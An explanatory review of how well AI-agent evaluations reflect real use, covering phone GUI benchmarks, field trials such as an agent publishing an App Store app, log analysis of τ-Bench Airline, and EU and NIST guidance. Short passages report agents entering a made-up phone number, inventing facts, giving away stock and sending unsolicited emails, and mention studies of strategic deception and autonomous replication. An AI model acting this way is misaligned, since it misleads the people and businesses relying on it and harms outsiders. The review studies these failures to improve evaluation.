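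A low starting score only partly explains GUI-Owl-1.5-4B's results. The model lost 7% of its success on the interruption tasks but 46% on the tasks with changed appearance. Gains and losses may also have cancelled out, as they did in the totals of the MobileGym phone study. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) makes such cancelling visible by reporting, for each change to a screenshot, both the net drop in accuracy and the "flip rate", the share of matched pairs whose result changed in either direction.

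### Phone settings

*B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024) prepared 45 virtual devices that differed in icon position, icon size, wallpaper, language and phone or tablet model. It tested three language models on 131 everyday tasks, using three of the devices.

| Virtual device | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with every app on the home screen | 55.7% | 39.7% | 36.9% |
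| Icons moved and resized | 48.9% | 31.3% | 19.3% |
| Icons moved and resized, new wallpaper, Korean | 42.8% | 25.5% | 16.8% |

These devices differ in several features at once, so the scores do not show which feature lowered performance. The wallpaper probably contributed little, because the agents received a text description of the screen instead of a picture.

To separate the causes, Lee and colleagues made five more devices, each differing from the standard one in a single way. Moving the icons lowered GPT-4o's performance most, because it had to search for the app it needed. When Wikipedia was missing from the home screen, GPT-4o sometimes opened Walmart's app instead. Changing the language had a smaller effect, especially when the new language was French. A reader who saw only the three-device comparison could easily have attributed most of the drop in performance to Korean.

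### App versions

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) changed the apps but kept the device the same. They built a simulator with six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and made eight versions of them. One was the default, three changed the appearance, and four changed the text, for example by translating it into German or adding misleading descriptions. Seven agents attempted 15 short tasks, in more than 10,000 runs altogether.

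The best-known result is that the success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the version. This calculation excludes the tasks that Kimi-VL failed in every version. Over all 15 tasks, the range was 29% to 2%. The version greatly affected the model's success rate in both calculations, but the first could make the model seem much more capable.

| Agent | Lowest average, all tasks | Highest average, all tasks |
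|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (difficult font) |
| Kimi-VL | 2% (German or adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (default) | 84% (difficult font) |

The same change affected models differently. With German text, Kimi-VL lost nearly all its successes, while Claude 4 Sonnet had its best average. GPT-4o did worst on the default version, though the margin was small enough to be chance.

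Claude and GPT-4o held up better on average, but this may be partly because they received a text list of the screen's elements as well as a screenshot, while UI-TARS had only the screenshot. In a small extra test without the list, GPT-4o completed 11% of tasks with each theme, default and dark, but a score that low had little room to fall.

A list of elements does not guarantee robustness either. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), three agents that select elements from such a list lost 20.0% to 62.5% of their success under visual noise.

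### Combined changes

The effect of one feature can depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Ullrich and colleagues found one when they tested UI-TARS at different screen resolutions.

| Resolution | Default theme | Dark theme | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% | 63 |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% | 2 |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% | 1 |

If this agent were tested only at the highest resolution, it would seem unable to use a dark theme. At the middle resolution, the theme hardly matters. Both measurements can be correct, but neither shows the effect of a dark theme in general.

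Customers' phones often combine features. One person may use a dark theme and large text, then see an advert in the middle of a task. Liu and colleagues normally test one disturbance at a time, so their results cannot show whether that combination lowers performance by more than the sum of the separate drops. Testing every pair of their 24 disturbances would take 276 combinations, and testing three at once or different levels of severity would add more. Evaluators have to choose which combinations to test, ideally starting with those that are common in real use.

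### From a drop to performance in use

A disturbed score is not a forecast of success in deployment. AndroidReality puts a disturbance in every task, and nobody knows how often users meet the same ones. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of real tasks contain a disturbance, with the same average effect as in the benchmark. Ignoring combinations, an agent's success rate in use would be

$$\mathrm{SR}_{\text{use}}=\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}-f\,\Delta.$$

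For GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, this gives 37.1% if every task contains a disturbance and 54.9% if one in ten does. Even the second figure assumes the mix of disturbances matches real use. Individual users' results can also differ greatly from the average, because someone who always uses large text meets that condition in every task.

Researchers also choose which disturbances to include. *D-GARA* (2025), an earlier Android benchmark, concentrates on interruptions such as low-battery warnings and location requests. An agent that handles pop-ups well but struggles with new layouts could look robust in *D-GARA* but fragile in AndroidReality. Adverts and misread pages caused failures on Alibaba's physical phones, so there is evidence from live apps for including some of these disturbances, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

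The eight agents in AndroidReality had between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) extends the approach to Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and measures success over three attempts. If one success in three is enough for a pass, this measure can greatly understate a disturbance's effect on a user who asks only once. An agent whose chance of success on each attempt fell from 90% to 50% would still pass 87.5% of the time, down from 99.9%.

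Adding realistic-looking disturbances to a virtual device does not make it physical. An emulator that lacked a bootloader or recovery partition still lacks them after pop-ups are added, and an imitation advert does not add a live account or a company's fraud checks. OpenApps is further from a customer's phone because its apps run in a browser and, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out, lack the full functionality of commercial products.

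Controlled changes can reveal only the effects of features that someone thought to vary. A physical phone has problems that nobody listed, such as the Android bug that appeared on Douyin's test phones after more than 25 days without a restart. If scores in a paired comparison were 15 points lower on hardware, and separate changes on the emulator accounted for 5 of those points, the other 10 would have to come from untested features, combinations of features, or chance.

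## Field trials, log analysis and reporting

Evaluators need results from physical hardware to do paired runs or correlations, and a list of features to vary to make controlled changes. An evaluator who has neither can still give the agent a real job and watch what it does, read the full logs of earlier runs, and report how the test environment differs from real use.

### Real jobs as tests

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defines an "open-world evaluation" as a long, messy, real task that an agent attempts once or a few times while people study its behaviour closely. The paper distinguishes these trials from ordinary benchmarks on five dimensions.

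| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and length | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One or a few |
| Human help | Only during set-up | Allowed when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability under test |
| Judging | One overall score | Close reading of the agent's records |

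No single dimension determines whether an evaluation is a field trial or a benchmark. MobileWorld-Real, for example, uses live apps on physical phones, but its 409 automatically judged tasks make it a benchmark in most other respects. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the related term "field testing" for tests in which people try out an application in realistic settings.

In Kapoor and colleagues' own first trial, Claude Opus 4.6, running as an agent in a program called OpenClaw, had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers wanted to know whether it could deal with security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and Apple's review, which were harder than writing the app.

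The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied, which the agent did every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. Partway through the trial, the agent found, unprompted, a cheaper way to run these checks and cut its costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

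People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw, and the fifth came when the agent could not find login details it had already received. The records also show that the agent entered a made-up phone number on Apple's form, a problem that was not visible in the result. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

The trial is good evidence that an agent could get a simple app through Apple's real App Store process in early 2026. An imitation App Store would have tested the agent against the benchmark designers' idea of that process. But Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the trial does not show how the agent would handle a rejection. The trial also ran on a virtual Mac, so its realism came from Apple's process rather than the hardware.

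In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real stock, customers and money. The shop lost a substantial amount in the first phase through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. In the second phase, with newer models, it made a weekly profit, but staff from the Wall Street Journal still talked the agent into giving away stock. The set-up also changed between phases, so the profit cannot be credited to the newer models alone.

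### What field trials give up

A single success shows that something is possible but says little about how often it would happen. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent attempts, then

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{all succeed})=p^k.$$

With $p=0.7$ and $k=5$, the chance of at least one success is 99.8%, and the chance that all five attempts succeed is 16.8%. Kapoor and colleagues mainly want to know the best an agent can do, which is closer to the first measure. A customer who relies on the agent every day cares more about the second. Estimating either requires repeated attempts. A hundred repeats of the App Store trial would cost about $100,000 at the same price per run and send a hundred test apps to Apple's reviewers.

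Conditions also change between trials. Apple can revise its rules, and a later agent may find an account of the first trial online. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method cannot rank models cleanly, since variation between runs may be larger than the difference between agents. Human help adds another uncertainty. The researchers treated the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, which they acknowledge was a judgement call.

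Live trials can also harm outsiders. The researchers kept the agent on a separate virtual machine, checked on it daily and relied on Apple's rule that a person must approve the final release. They still noticed the invented phone number only when they read the records later. In AI Village, a project that gives several agents open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend having a second agent watch the first in real time.

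Realistic trials of the most dangerous abilities may never be acceptable. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication in models released up to mid-2025. None of the studies had high external validity. The reviewers suspect that responsible research cannot reach that standard for some of these properties, and they warn against taking the missing evidence as a sign that the ability is absent.

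### Reading complete runs

A log records what the agent received, each action it took, how the environment responded and how the test scored the result. A pass-or-fail score includes only the last of these. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which reading the logs showed that a score was wrong.

| What the logs showed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Agents found the answers online, or in later versions of the code they had to fix | Too high |
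| A cybersecurity test lacked some software packages | Too low; installing them raised performance by 10% |
| HCAST, a set of software tasks, had a scoring bug | 16% too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, accepted too narrow a range of answers | 17% too low for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| A model refused a task, and the test recorded a failure | Too low as a measure of ability |

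Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. An AI agent plays an airline's customer-service worker. It talks to a customer played by another AI model, looks things up in a database and has to follow a written policy. The usual measure is the chance that the agent succeeds every time in $k$ attempts. If it passes task $i$ in $c_i$ of $n_i$ runs, the estimate over $T$ tasks is

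$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{n_i}{k}.$$

Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models with $k=5$. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did relatively worse. Two AI judges then read the failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key. They checked, in order, whether the agent obeyed the policy, whether it did what the customer asked, and, if so, whether the answer key contradicted the policy or the database, or allowed only one reading of an unclear request. The judges attributed a failure to the test only if the answer to all three questions was yes. People then checked every task.

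Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database, tools or marking. One tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Nearly all of that rise comes from the smaller denominator. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 successes and 40.0% on 25 is 10, so the flawed tasks had contributed almost none. If we treat the flawed tasks as untestable, like the bootloader tasks in the Android security study, the average for the full suite could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The 40.0% is the right estimate only if agents would do equally well on repaired versions of the flawed tasks. It would be too high if the reviewers had mistaken some hard but fair tasks for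 flawed ones, which is a risk when the search for flawed tasks starts from those that nearly everyone fails.

Other reviewers did not pick exactly the same tasks.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged by hand | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

The AI judges found nearly all the flaws but also flagged many tasks that people considered sound. Using GPT-5 alone would have shrunk the benchmark to 15 tasks.

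Critics of log analysis argue that a properly built benchmark would not need it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. That is true, but many of τ-Bench's faults were ordinary mistakes, such as mismatched names and dates, that more checking before release could have caught. Critics also point out that AI judges bring back the problems of automatic scoring, at extra cost. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely often teaches an evaluator more than additional runs. People still need to check the judges' labels, because the judges raise false alarms.

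### What a log leaves out

A log records only what happened in the environment where the agent ran. An emulator log can show that the emulator froze, but not whether the same app would have blocked a payment on a customer's phone. If the emulator's screen first differs from the phone's at step five, the log cannot show what the agent would have done on the phone after that. If a task cannot start on an emulator, there is no run to analyze.

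Logs can still reveal likely problems. In 13 of τ-Bench's 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar. This is a good reason to choose Gemini 2.5 Flash over GPT-4 Turbo for work with pushy customers, but the logs do not show how or how often real customers argue.

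The number of improper concessions an agent makes depends heavily on how often customers are pushy. Suppose one agent gives in to 5% of pushy customers and another to 20%. If 1% of customers are pushy, the agents will make 5 and 20 improper concessions, respectively, in every 10,000 conversations. If half are pushy, they will make 250 and 1,000. An airline can find out which case is closer to its own only from deployment data.

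### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

The European Union's AI Act contains the only requirements discussed here that are law. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, the chairs of the voluntary Code of Practice describe its safety chapter as one way to comply with some of the Act's duties. A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the Act and show this some other way. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that, under the timetable at the code's publication, the duties would apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

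According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code commit to external validity and to eliciting a model's abilities with methods that match both its expected use and the resources of people who might misuse it. A test with weak tools or a small budget could therefore fail to meet the second commitment even if the environment looks realistic. Signatories also submit a report on the model's risks and evaluations before release, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

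These commitments cover few of the evaluations in the earlier sections. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems as such, so it places no duty on a university that publishes a phone benchmark or a company that only builds a phone agent on someone else's model.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. Princeton University's comments on the draft summarise its first two practices as defining the objective clearly and then choosing benchmarks that meet it. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The lack of a final version matters particularly for agents' test environments,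 because the international guidance from NAAIMES (2026) leaves their set-up to other documents, including this draft.

NIST has also begun to look beyond benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests of real-world effects. According to a March 2026 NIST report, monitoring after release is necessary to confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions, but validated monitoring methods are only starting to appear. The newest draft, which accompanies NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

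### Two proposals from researchers

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a public system that gathers evaluation results and shows what is missing from each report. They used 52 papers to list the information a report should include, such as the test's purpose, the ability it is meant to measure, its context and its validity. They then refined the system through interviews with 12 practitioners. The system also checks whether enough settings are available to repeat a result, who reported it, and whether different groups' scores agree.

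The survey of existing reports found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the evaluation. Every agent benchmark result lacked the evaluation plan and limits. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Some of the missing details may be in papers that the system has not captured, but a reader who relies on the public collection would not find them.

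Even a complete set of these basic settings would not be enough for a phone test, because a result could pass the check without stating whether the phone was virtual or physical. The system also makes gaps visible but does not otherwise penalize them. Reuel and colleagues chose this approach because compulsory forms have rarely caught on.

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) start from the claim someone wants to make. Their "evaluation contract" specifies the ability in question, the number of opportunities for success or failure, the conditions the claim covers, how the data were produced, and who had access to them and chose the comparison.

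Their example is self-driving cars. California's reports record how often a human driver or the car ended automated driving during tests. A company that tests on quiet roads may have fewer of these events than one that tests in a busy city, even if its cars are no safer. A study of Waymo's cars allows a better comparison because it measures crashes over 7.14 million miles and compares them with a benchmark for human drivers, but its conclusions apply only to similar places and conditions and depend on data that Waymo controls. The contract is a conceptual proposal, and its developers have not tested whether it improves evaluations.

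| Source | Status | What it asks about representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign; one way to meet legal duties | How the environment differs from real use, how diverse it is, and whether the methods suit the expected use |
| NIST's benchmark draft | Voluntary | Whether the chosen benchmark meets a stated objective |
| Evaluation Cards | Research proposal with a working system | Purpose, context, validity, settings and who reported the result |
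| Evaluation contract | Research proposal | Which claim the data can support, and under what conditions |

### The questions applied to τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues' analysis of τ-Bench Airline answers some of these questions well.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What ability is under test? | Reliable customer service for an airline |
| How does the environment differ from real use? | An AI model plays the customer, and the database is simulated |
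| How many opportunities were there to give in to pressure? | 13 of the 25 sound tasks; the share among real customers is unknown |
| To which conditions does the result apply? | One set of airline policies, with simulated customers |
| How did the data come about? | Automatic marking, then AI judges and a check by people |
| Who produced the result, and can others check it? | Researchers outside the companies that made the models, who published the transcripts behind the task review |

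Half of the answer keys or tasks behind the published score of 20.8% were unsound. A reporting form would reveal this if it asked how the answers were marked, but not if it asked only for the model, the settings and the number of tasks. Even the corrected score does not show how the model would perform with real customers, and more detail about the simulation would not change that. An airline could begin to find out by comparing the simulated conversations with a sample of its own.

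### Cheap tests and realistic tests

Benchmarks give every agent the same tasks under nearly the same conditions, and evaluators can repeat them often enough to detect small differences. Kapoor and colleagues want to keep benchmarks because they also give researchers a shared target. Even when most agents score close to 100% on a benchmark, evaluators can still use it to compare their cost and reliability.

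The case for realistic tests is that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, so an agent's score can rise faster than its usefulness. Automatic scoring also misses qualities that users care about. Kapoor and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluator METR that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. As agents improve, a convincing imitation of the work they do also becomes more expensive to build, and using real work may eventually be cheaper.

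Benchmarks and field trials also differ in how testers can deal with faults. Correcting a benchmark can take months, and testers then have to rerun older models to keep the scores comparable. In a field trial, a rehearsal can reveal a fault, and a person can step in if one appears later. But this flexibility makes the trial's result harder to compare with others.

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, and Lin, Guo and colleagues propose using data from deployed systems in the same way. How much of each an evaluator needs depends on the decision. A company choosing between two phone agents needs many matched runs, because one impressive success could be luck. For Apple, one approved app was enough warning to start preparing for a wave of apps submitted by agents. The researchers told the company about it four weeks before they published.
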